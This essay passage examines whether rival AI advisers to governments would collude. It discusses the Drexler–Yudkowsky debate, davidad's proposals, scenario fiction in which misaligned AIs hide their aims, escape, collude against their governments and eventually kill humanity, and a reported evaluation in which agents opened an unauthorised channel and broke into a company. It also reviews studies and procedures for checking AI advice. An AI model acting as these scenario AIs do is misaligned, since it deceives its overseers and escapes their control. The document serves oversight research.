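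Drexler also wants designers to limit which AIs can communicate and what each one knows. He would use fixed models that treat every question as new, so that they have no past dealings on which to build trust. He thinks organisations would want most of this anyway, since competing proposals improve quality and independent critics catch mistakes. In *The Open Agency Model*, he calls this arrangement an open agency, as opposed to a single opaque agent. People choose between the proposed plans, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems in them.

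The table lists his six conditions, with an estimate of how well AI advisers would meet each one if officials simply bought them from rival companies.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Advisers bought from rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many | Few |
| Effect of one defector | The plot survives | The plot fails | The plot fails if officials believe the defector |
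| Variety | They have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims | Opposed over contracts, but similar in training |
| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Information flows through few channels | They may read the same files and one another's reports |
| Dealings | Repeated, with visible results | One decision at a time | Repeated, perhaps for years |
| Knowledge of these facts | They all share it | They lack it | Each could learn much of it from the news |

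On most of these conditions, the purchased advisers are closer to the arrangement that makes collusion easier. Drexler is arguing about what careful designers could build, so this is no objection to him. But a government can't rely on his argument just because it has contracts with three companies.

### What they disagree about

When Drexler put his case online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that it showed "a certain hubris". He wrote that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to be able to prevent it. The entities might find a strategy that nobody had foreseen, or just decide to cooperate. Drexler answered that justifying the dismissal of a promising approach would take "something like a theorem", and that general remarks about smart entities were not enough.

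Yudkowsky didn't claim to have a theorem. He agreed that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a traitor, and that another possible group would cooperate with humanity. But he doubted that anyone could produce a suitable group with current training methods before it was too late. So both men accept that safe combinations are possible in principle, but disagree about whether engineers could find and build one.

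They also picture AI differently. Yudkowsky imagines agents with lasting aims, while Drexler treats intelligence as an ability that people can use without building it into an agent. He points out that a language model can learn a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acquiring goals of its own. His point is more reassuring about a system that answers single questions than about an adviser that remembers months of conversations and works towards a minister's goals.

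Yudkowsky was willing to believe that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would use them to prevent disaster when stronger AIs arrived six months later. Drexler replied that the weaker AIs could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on a country's defences, and could help people build better defences before the stronger ones arrived. If Drexler is right, independent advice doesn't have to last forever, provided governments use it well while they have it.

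Yudkowsky also objects that AIs watching one another for lies have to think about other minds and about deception, the subjects he would least like them to understand. He would prefer an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. An AI adviser under that rule couldn't give useful advice about a foreign government's intentions.

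A commenter asked what an AI would gain by telling the truth. People would stop using any AI they caught in a serious lie, so each of the 20 has a reason to confess before another does. Whether this is enough depends on the reward. Suppose complete control is again worth 100, and the plotters would share it equally. If officials can reliably promise an informer something worth 10, that is more than a one-twentieth share, worth 5, even if the plot is certain to succeed. With only two plotters, each share is worth 50, so the reward is better only if the plot has less than a 20 percent chance of success.

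But the promise has to be believable. An AI that admits it knew about a plot gives officials a reason to shut it down along with the other plotters. If it expects nothing for confessing, even a small share in a risky plot looks better than coming forward. Drexler and Yudkowsky both treat the AIs' temptation to cheat each other as important, but whether the AIs cooperate against people may depend heavily on whether they can trust people.

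The number of AIs that a plot needs also matters. Another commenter objected that new dictators often purge their inner circle to keep it small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both could be right, because a coup can succeed even if some of the inner circle stay loyal to the dictator, but advisers can hide a fact from an official only if nobody the official would believe reveals it.

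The argument for collusion is weaker if some of the AIs are loyal to people, even imperfectly. A third participant thought that cooperation might then favour humanity, because loyal AIs share an aim that gives them a lasting reason to work together. On this view, AIs with unrelated aims are allies only until one can overpower the rest. Yudkowsky answered that AIs can gain from cooperating without having similar aims. That explains how AIs with unrelated aims could form an alliance, but not how long it would last.

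### Large groups and pairs

A researcher who writes under the name davidad takes a position between the two. He finds Drexler's reasons convincing, but thinks that making collusion very unlikely takes careful design and a large group of AIs. With only two unrestricted AIs, he agrees with Yudkowsky that collusion probably approaches certainty as they become more intelligent. His example is a debate in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is less pessimistic and thinks coordination concerns don't obviously doom such debates.

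*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes using a large group of AIs to estimate the state of the world and then combining their estimates, partly to make collusion harder. Elsewhere in the plan, AIs would only suggest where a checking program should look, so bad suggestions could slow the program down but couldn't make it accept a wrong answer.

This second idea avoids the dispute about collusion, because the answer doesn't depend on the AIs' honesty. But it works only for questions that people can state mathematically and a program can check. No such program exists for the question of whether Beijing would back down over a blockade, so an official would still have to rely on advisers. In davidad's draft plan, people would first have to help build and understand a formal model of the relevant parts of the world. He wrote in 2024 that a later research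 programme had made the draft largely outdated.

If davidad is right, buying advice from two companies is a reasonable precaution while the AIs have limited ability, but it gets less reliable as they improve. Many governments would find two a natural number, since they might think of the second adviser as a check on the first and see no need for 30 more.

### The bargain with DeepCent-2

The race ending of AI 2027 is a story about two rival AI advisers. By early 2028, officials in Washington trust Agent-5, and only DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart, understands what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2 is slightly superhuman by then and naturally suspicious of an adversary. It recognises Agent-5's behaviour because it would do the same if it had the chance.

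The two AIs have different aims, so they aren't automatically allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then helps persuade its own country to build more weapons, until both countries are heavily armed. In 2029, after long debates in which AIs assist both sides, the governments agree to end the arms race. The AIs themselves propose the central term of the deal, under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Its official purpose is to make America and China flourish, along with everyone else.

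In the AI 2027 scenario, international monitors watch as the United States replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China does the same with its own AI. The treaty is a real compromise, but between the two AIs rather than the two countries, because the AIs preferred not to fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both and has no rival that could gain by exposing it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

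An appendix explains why two parties that distrust each other might accept a shared successor to their AIs. They design the new AI together to carry out their agreement, and it gradually replaces both existing AIs. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight its whole adversary as well as the new AI in 30 percent of its own infrastructure. Hiding a few data centres also becomes risky, because the new AI is bound to hunt them down.

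This is a detailed example of the trusted enforcer Yudkowsky has in mind, and it would work equally well for honest governments. But it works only if the parties can control the new AI's goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that impossible today and expect it to become easy only after someone has worked out how to align superintelligence. In the story, the AIs have this ability and the governments don't, so the AIs write a treaty that suits their own goals and the governments sign a description of it.

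DeepCent-2 could have warned Chinese leaders about Agent-5. In late 2027, China's General Secretary is already offering large concessions for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with a case that advanced AI may be misaligned. But DeepCent-2 has hidden aims, and explaining how it recognised Agent-5's behaviour would invite questions about itself. American officials would also have had good reason to doubt a warning from China's AI, so telling the truth might have badly damaged DeepCent-2's own prospects while changing little in Washington.

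The story leaves out what the two AIs offered each other in 2028 and how close they came to failing. Each country also depends on one misaligned AI, so the ending tests how two misaligned advisers would treat each other when neither country has an honest one.

### A scenario with an honest rival

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Elara-3, an American rival to Agent-4, tests Agent-4. The results look ambiguous to human experts but still lead the President to order Agent-4's shutdown.

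By then, Agent-4 has an ally. Chinese hackers have stolen a copy of it, and that copy has allied with DeepCent's own misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. Each would like to cooperate while that is useful and then seize power alone. Their alliance holds because neither is ever strong enough to seize power alone. The tests don't reveal any of this, and Washington doesn't learn of the theft.

Chinese researchers ask DeepCent's AI to help them interpret the American test results. It persuades most of them to doubt the results, and they lean towards thinking Agent-4 is more trustworthy than Elara-3. The two governments have the same published findings but reach opposite conclusions, because the adviser explaining the findings in Beijing is Agent-4's partner.

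DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, but Agent-4 has already escaped, and more than a dozen countries start using it. In late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chances of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning people against one another. They try to push the world towards war. In December, Iran attacks a data centre owned by Elara-3's makers, but the United States limits its retaliation. Only after this do the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They would leave Earth alone if Deep-2 got half of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 got a quarter. Elara-3 would look after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 negotiates with them and then reports the entire discussion to the White House, which decides that the deal is the only way forward despite the risks.

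Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments they advise about an arms control treaty but not about the agreement to divide the universe. The three AIs design another Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements. This time humanity survives and spreads into space, but permanently loses three quarters of the universe.

The rival AI Elara-3 produces findings that help persuade the President to give up the country's most capable AI. It later convinces American leaders not to ignore the threats against them, and tells them about an offer it could have kept secret. In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody does any of these things for officials in Washington.

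But Elara-3 doesn't stop the two misaligned AIs from cooperating, and its evidence isn't clear enough to convince other countries. It also ends up making a deal with the two AIs. The White House knows and accepts the terms, so the deal isn't collusion against it. Many other governments, including close American allies, also use Elara-3, but they are worse off because only the highest levels of the US government know about the division of the universe.

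In early 2028, the treaty forces countries to shut down most of their AI computing power, and some people want to withdraw. All the AIs advise every country to stay in. Elara-3 and Agent-4 are rivals, but they agree on this because they have already made a bargain. A minister in a country with access to both could easily mistake their agreement for two independent opinions. Their advice may still be good, since the alternative could be war.

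The scenario's author expected more competition to lead to a very different outcome from AI 2027, but arrived at something close to its slowdown ending. He tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, and ran into problems with both. He admits that this may only show a lack of imagination, and that he took Consensus-1 from AI 2027, so the two stories are not independent evidence that rival AIs would settle their differences this way. He also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

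Kokotajlo liked the scenario, though he thought the crisis followed by a grand treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic. He added that such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Before reading it, he had not thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do if they met in these circumstances.

The author concludes that greater variety among AIs has an uncertain effect, because it makes both a trustworthy AI and a dangerous one more likely to appear. Suppose that each company independently has a 20 percent chance of building a trustworthy AI and otherwise builds an untrustworthy one. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one trustworthy AI from 20 to 49 percent, but it also raises the chance of at least one untrustworthy AI from 80 to 99 percent. If the companies all use similar methods, they are more likely to succeed or fail together,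 so adding companies raises both chances by less.

What happens next depends on whether honest or misaligned AIs have the advantage. The author thinks honest AIs benefit because questions can expose the holes in a false story, and because people who recognise their honesty support them. In the scenario, that support gives Elara-3 enough computing power to overtake its rivals. Misaligned AIs benefit wherever it is easier to cause harm than to prevent it. They can also act at once, while an AI that defers to people has to wait for permission, and Elara-3's human overseers may need days to agree.

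## How officials could obtain and use independent AI advice

An official can use a rival company's AI to check their main AI adviser only if their department permits it. The official then has to keep the advisers from influencing one another and decide what to do when they disagree. By late 2026, the US government had mostly solved the access problem, at least for unclassified work.

### Which models US officials can use

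The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, runs a website called USAi where agencies can try AI models. It launched with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to FedScoop. GSA also negotiated government-wide discounts through a programme called OneGov. In 2025, an agency could get up to a year of Anthropic's Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025) and, under a later agreement, xAI's Grok for 42 cents (GSA, 2025). FedScoop reported that by the summer of 2026, millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under OneGov deals that were about to expire. A GSA director said some suppliers had already agreed to extend their offers.

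The Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was the only model on it, which made the platform close to an advice monoculture, although a fairly mundane one. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

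On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a Pentagon news article, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". But Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the portal is cleared only for unclassified information, including sensitive material. A general therefore can't use it to check a claim based on secret satellite photographs.

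One office can now have several models, but its staff may not compare them. Someone filling out a travel form has no reason to consult three chatbots, and people who have a favourite may never open the others.

In 2025, the Guardian reported that Humphrey, the British government's set of AI tools for civil servants, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government paid for them as it used them, through its existing cloud contracts, which makes it easier to change suppliers. But civil servants may see only a tool's name, not the model behind it, so someone who consults two tools could be using the same model twice.

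### How the government dropped Claude

Officials can lose an AI adviser for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its advice. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any AI it bought for any purpose it considered lawful. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the General Services Administration removed the company from USAi and from its main purchasing list.

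The order reached well beyond the military. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Claude was available to nearly 10,000 scientists. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had just used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

A month later, a federal court in California put the order on hold, and GSA restored Claude to its previous position. In August, the judge ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Civilian agencies can therefore still use Claude.

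The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a different court upheld this by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. By then the Pentagon was already moving its classified AI work to other suppliers and aimed to finish by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties have asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent,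 *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

How much an office loses when it drops from three suppliers to two depends on what it used them for. If models' errors are as closely correlated as Spiro found for forecasts, the effective number of advisers falls only from about 1.18 to 1.13. The loss is greater if the office wants to detect models that favour the companies that made them, because two companies are more likely to share an interest in a decision than three are.

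Other suppliers have also seen that Anthropic suffered for refusing the government. They may become less willing to refuse it themselves, and might make their models more agreeable too. But a company could easily let its models give unwelcome advice without refusing to support the government's uses of them.

### How close the leading companies are

In AI 2027, officials have no good alternative to Agent-5 because OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. The real companies are closer together, at least in their released models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead represents about four months of progress. But on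 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

An official who distrusts one of these models can therefore consult another of similar general ability. Military staff are the exception, because the ban on Claude leaves them with models from only one of the two leading companies.

The tie is weaker evidence about the future. Epoch's comparison covers only models that outsiders can use, and companies can keep their strongest models to themselves. The scenario has a single leader, which doesn't fit November 2026 well, but two companies that are level now could still be far apart once AI does most of the research.

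### Asking advisers separately

A second model's agreement is worth less if that model has seen the first model's answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which language models saw a simulated group of peers agree on a wrong answer. The models then gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. They made fewer of these errors if one peer argued for the right answer.

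In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), the sociologist Petter Törnberg recommends that when AI agents review scientific papers, each reviewer's assessment be recorded before the reviewers see one another's. He also recommends using reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and keeping a record of which model wrote what. He presents these as ideas to test, because rules that work for people may not work for AI agents.

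In everyday office work, officials can unintentionally let one chatbot's answer influence another's. An official might ask a second chatbot whether it agrees with the first, or upload a briefing that a colleague wrote with the first one's help. The second chatbot would then be responding to the first one's view, but the official might think it had reached the same view independently.

Keeping AI advisers separate is harder still when they are agents that can act on their own. Törnberg describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation. Several agents with access to a ministry's network might also find a way to communicate, which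 three chatbots in separate browser windows can't do.

### Why good advisers often disagree

Officials who have many independent advisers will see a lot of disagreement, and may wrongly conclude that the panel is failing. Suppose 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. But all 20 are right only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), and exactly one is wrong about 27 percent of the time (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹). In the other 61 percent of cases, at least two advisers disagree with the rest.

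Sasahara and colleagues call this visible dissent and define it as at least two votes on each side. They don't count a lone dissenter, because a single adviser's mistake could explain the disagreement.

As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain, and the advisers' accuracy determines which does so faster. If each adviser is right with probability p, each additional adviser in a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of a nearly unanimous vote by roughly p. The two factors are equal at p = 0.8. With less accurate advisers, the chance of a nearly unanimous vote shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority, so a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 32 advisers who are each right 75 percent of the time, 14 who are right 70 percent of the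 time, or 6 who are right 60 percent of the time.

Even small panels often disagree. Three independent advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time will disagree on 48 percent of questions, because all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time.

An official also has reason to trust a narrow majority less than a large one. If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other. A two-to-one split among these three advisers therefore leaves the majority with an 80 percent chance of being right, the same as a single adviser. If all three agree, they have about a 98 percent chance of being right. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only about 85 percent of the time when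 the vote is eight to six.

Advisers who rarely disagree may be making the same errors. An office that knew how accurate its advisers were could work out how often they would disagree if their errors were independent, then compare this with its records. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall in disagreement a dissent deficit. They treat it as evidence of shared errors only after allowing for unequal accuracy and for some questions being harder than others. In the earlier example, two advisers who find the same tenth of questions hard disagree on 8.3 percent of all questions, compared with the 14.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

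### How people respond to a panel of AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how well people use advice from several AIs. They recruited 348 people online in Japan and asked each to make 50 predictions. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They gave an answer, saw advice and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70 percent of cases. Without advice, people were right in about 64 percent.

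Three AIs helped a little more than one on two of the tasks, raising average accuracy from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income questions and median accuracy from 64 to 68 percent on the dating questions. They made no significant difference on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

When all three AIs gave the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one usually switched. On the income questions, they kept the right answer only 21 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when one of the three AIs agreed with them. Having one AI agree also raised the rate on the other two tasks, from 42 to 75 percent on reoffending and from 32 to 65 percent on dating.

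But a dissenting AI also made people less likely to accept good advice. Participants who had an income question wrong switched to the right answer 90 percent of the time when all three AIs had it right, but 46 percent of the time when only two did.

People advised by five AIs still improved on their first answers when one dissented, but not when the panel split three to two. Participants who saw a split also became less confident. One participant who had three advisers wrote that it was confusing when they disagreed. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs faces, names and a conversational style, but this did not significantly affect accuracy.

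A minister with a week to decide and a staff to help might handle disagreement better than the participants, who were paid $5.50 to answer short questions for about 50 minutes. The AIs in the experiment were also much simpler than a modern chatbot. But the experiment may understate the danger of unanimity, because Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose models whose answers varied. Commercial models share many mistakes, so officials could see unanimous wrong answers more often.

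People are also poor at allowing for sources that share an error. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) had people make decisions from evidence that could be correlated, depending on the facts they were trying to establish. Too much evidence pointing one way could then be a warning, as when a product has only perfect reviews. In the preregistered design, some people decided alone and others in groups of three. Participants performed poorly, and groups were about as accurate as individuals. Encouragingly, members of mixed groups tended to be more honest with one another when the evidence could be correlated.

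An official therefore can't count on discussion alone to show a committee how weak the evidence is when three AIs agree. It might help to set a rule in advance that agreement among commercial models counts as little more than one opinion. Officials would then have a reason to look for other evidence before seeing how convincing the three answers were.

### Hearing two AIs argue

When two AIs disagree, the official has to judge between advisers who may both know more about the subject than the official does. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to have AIs argue. Two AI models read a long story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with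 60 percent without the debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

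Debate between AIs can also help people judge disputed real-world claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two AIs argue than after consulting one.

These results are promising for an official whose advisers have read files that the official has not. But in the 2024 experiments, one debater was always defending the right answer, which might not be true of government advisers. If two commercial models share a mistake about a foreign army, neither will argue for the truth. Khan and colleagues' judges could also see which quotations came from the story. An official would need a similar way to check quotations from intelligence reports, and even a real quotation can come from a source who lied, as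 Curveball did.

The debaters were also roughly equal in ability, and much weaker than the models of late 2026. The experiments don't show what happens when one debater is far more capable than the other.

An official whose advisers all agree could ask an AI to argue against them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* that an AI arguing against another AI's recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on that recommendation. But an assigned critic provides weaker evidence than a sincere one, as with people. An AI told to object will object to good advice as well as bad, so officials can learn only from checking whether its arguments are sound. If a model disagrees when asked a neutral question, the disagreement itself is also evidence that the advice may be wrong.

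Tsuchiya and Baba also suggest having the AIs debate among themselves first, then giving the user a summary of the case for and against. This would save time and might reduce confusion, but they warn that too much filtering could hide disagreements the user ought to see. A government would also have to trust whichever AI wrote the summary.

### When to follow the better adviser

If one AI is more reliable than everyone else, an official might do best to follow it and disregard all other opinions. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange uses the term AI preemptionism for the view that a reliable AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. He explains that if the AI is right more often than its user, any compromise between their opinions risks making the result less accurate.

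Lange rejects this view, partly because a reliable AI may still have missed something that the user knows. Its record of success can also lead people to assume that it has considered everything. Someone who stops reasoning independently will find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes.

On Lange's alternative, the AI's answer is one strong reason among others. Users should normally defer to a reliable AI. But they should reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, if there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it, or if they know something relevant that the AI plausibly did not consider.

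This is a sensible rule when several companies have models of similar ability, because an official following it would reconsider one leading model's advice if another disagreed. It gives less protection against an adviser like Agent-5. Weaker AIs would not be comparably reliable, so an official could disregard them all and still be following the rule. Evidence of bias would also be hard to find if the adviser distorted only a few answers. The official would mostly have to rely on knowing something that Agent-5 had not considered, which would be rare.

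### A procedure and its costs

An office could combine these findings into five steps. No one has tested the steps together in a government, so the table gives the reasoning behind each one rather than a measured benefit.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Against an adviser far abler than its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a human judgement first | People give way to a confident or unanimous panel | Staff time, and a first answer that may prove embarrassing | Shows how often the adviser changes minds, but not whether it should |
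| Ask models from different makers separately | One company's model makes a mistake or favours its maker | Staff time and security approval for each model | Mostly fails, because the rivals can't judge its best arguments |
| Give the models different source material | Several answers depend on one bad source | Each model knows less | Helps if the adviser can't influence the sources |
| Keep staff who have their own sources | All the models have the same gap in their knowledge | Salaries, training and years of effort | Helps for as long as officials listen to them |
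| Investigate dissent | A correct warning goes unanswered | Delay | Mostly fails if the adviser can explain the dissent away |

The first step is for an official to write down an answer, a confidence level and the main reasons before opening any AI, which takes only a few minutes for most questions. This is not enough protection by itself, since participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment all did something similar and still gave way to unanimous wrong advice. It is mainly useful as a record. After a year, an office could see how often the AIs had changed officials' minds and, where the outcome was known, whether the changes were for the better.

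The office should ask each model the same neutral question in a new conversation. It should save the answers before comparing them, record the exact version of each model, and not have any model summarise the others' answers. Licences have been cheap, though a price of 42 cents per agency was clearly promotional. The staff time needed to read three long answers instead of one is likely to cost more than the licences, and so is getting each model cleared for secret material.

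Giving the models different source material makes their agreement more informative but reduces the accuracy of each answer. Suppose a model that sees the whole file on a suspected missile factory is right 90 percent of the time, while two models that each see a different half are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The two agree in 68 percent of cases, and when they do, they are right about 94 percent of the time. In the other 32 percent they disagree, and the official learns only that someone needs to look more closely. The office can recover some of the lost accuracy by saving both answers and then giving each model the other half of the file. This is probably worth the trouble for a decision about war, but not for a routine purchase.

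Giving the models different files won't fill a gap that they all have from training. The office also needs people who can speak to an informant, visit a site or read an original document. These staff are the most expensive part of the procedure, and they are the easiest to cut because on most days they will be slower and less accurate than the AIs. They also stop being independent if they get their information from the same AIs. An analyst who uses Gemini to draft an assessment may repeat Gemini's mistake, and an official who then checks the assessment against Gemini would find that the two match. These staff can still use AI if they record their own conclusions first and keep a list of the sources they checked themselves.

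An office can't investigate every disagreement if its advisers disagree on nearly half of all questions. It could begin with the decisions that would be hardest to reverse. The investigator would look for the fact the two answers disagree about, such as whether a factory exists, and check it against a source that neither adviser supplied. Some disagreements are about values, and investigation won't settle those. Sasahara and colleagues limit their method to questions with a right answer. They recommend showing a minority's warning about a serious danger even when the system presents a single agreed answer.

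Whoever investigates should also reply to the dissenter in writing, which nobody had to do when the Energy Department objected to the assessment of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Törnberg suggests that scientific records should link each correction to any later work that relied on the disputed claim. A government could do the same with estimates, so that serious doubts about a source like Curveball would reach everyone who had used the source's reports.

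An adviser with its own aims could exploit this step to prevent a decision, raising one objection after another so that the investigations cause delay. The office would therefore need a deadline for each investigation and someone with authority to end it, much like the custodian in Alexander George's scheme. An AI that is also advising on the question should not hold that authority.

The steps that depend on access to facts, such as a photograph that shows an empty field, are the most useful against a much more capable adviser. The second and fifth steps depend more on skill. If the adviser said that the factory was underground, a weaker AI might not be able to judge whether this was plausible, and the official would have to find another fact to check. Once the adviser decides where satellites point or which reports reach the minister, the office can complete all five steps and still learn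 only what the adviser allows.
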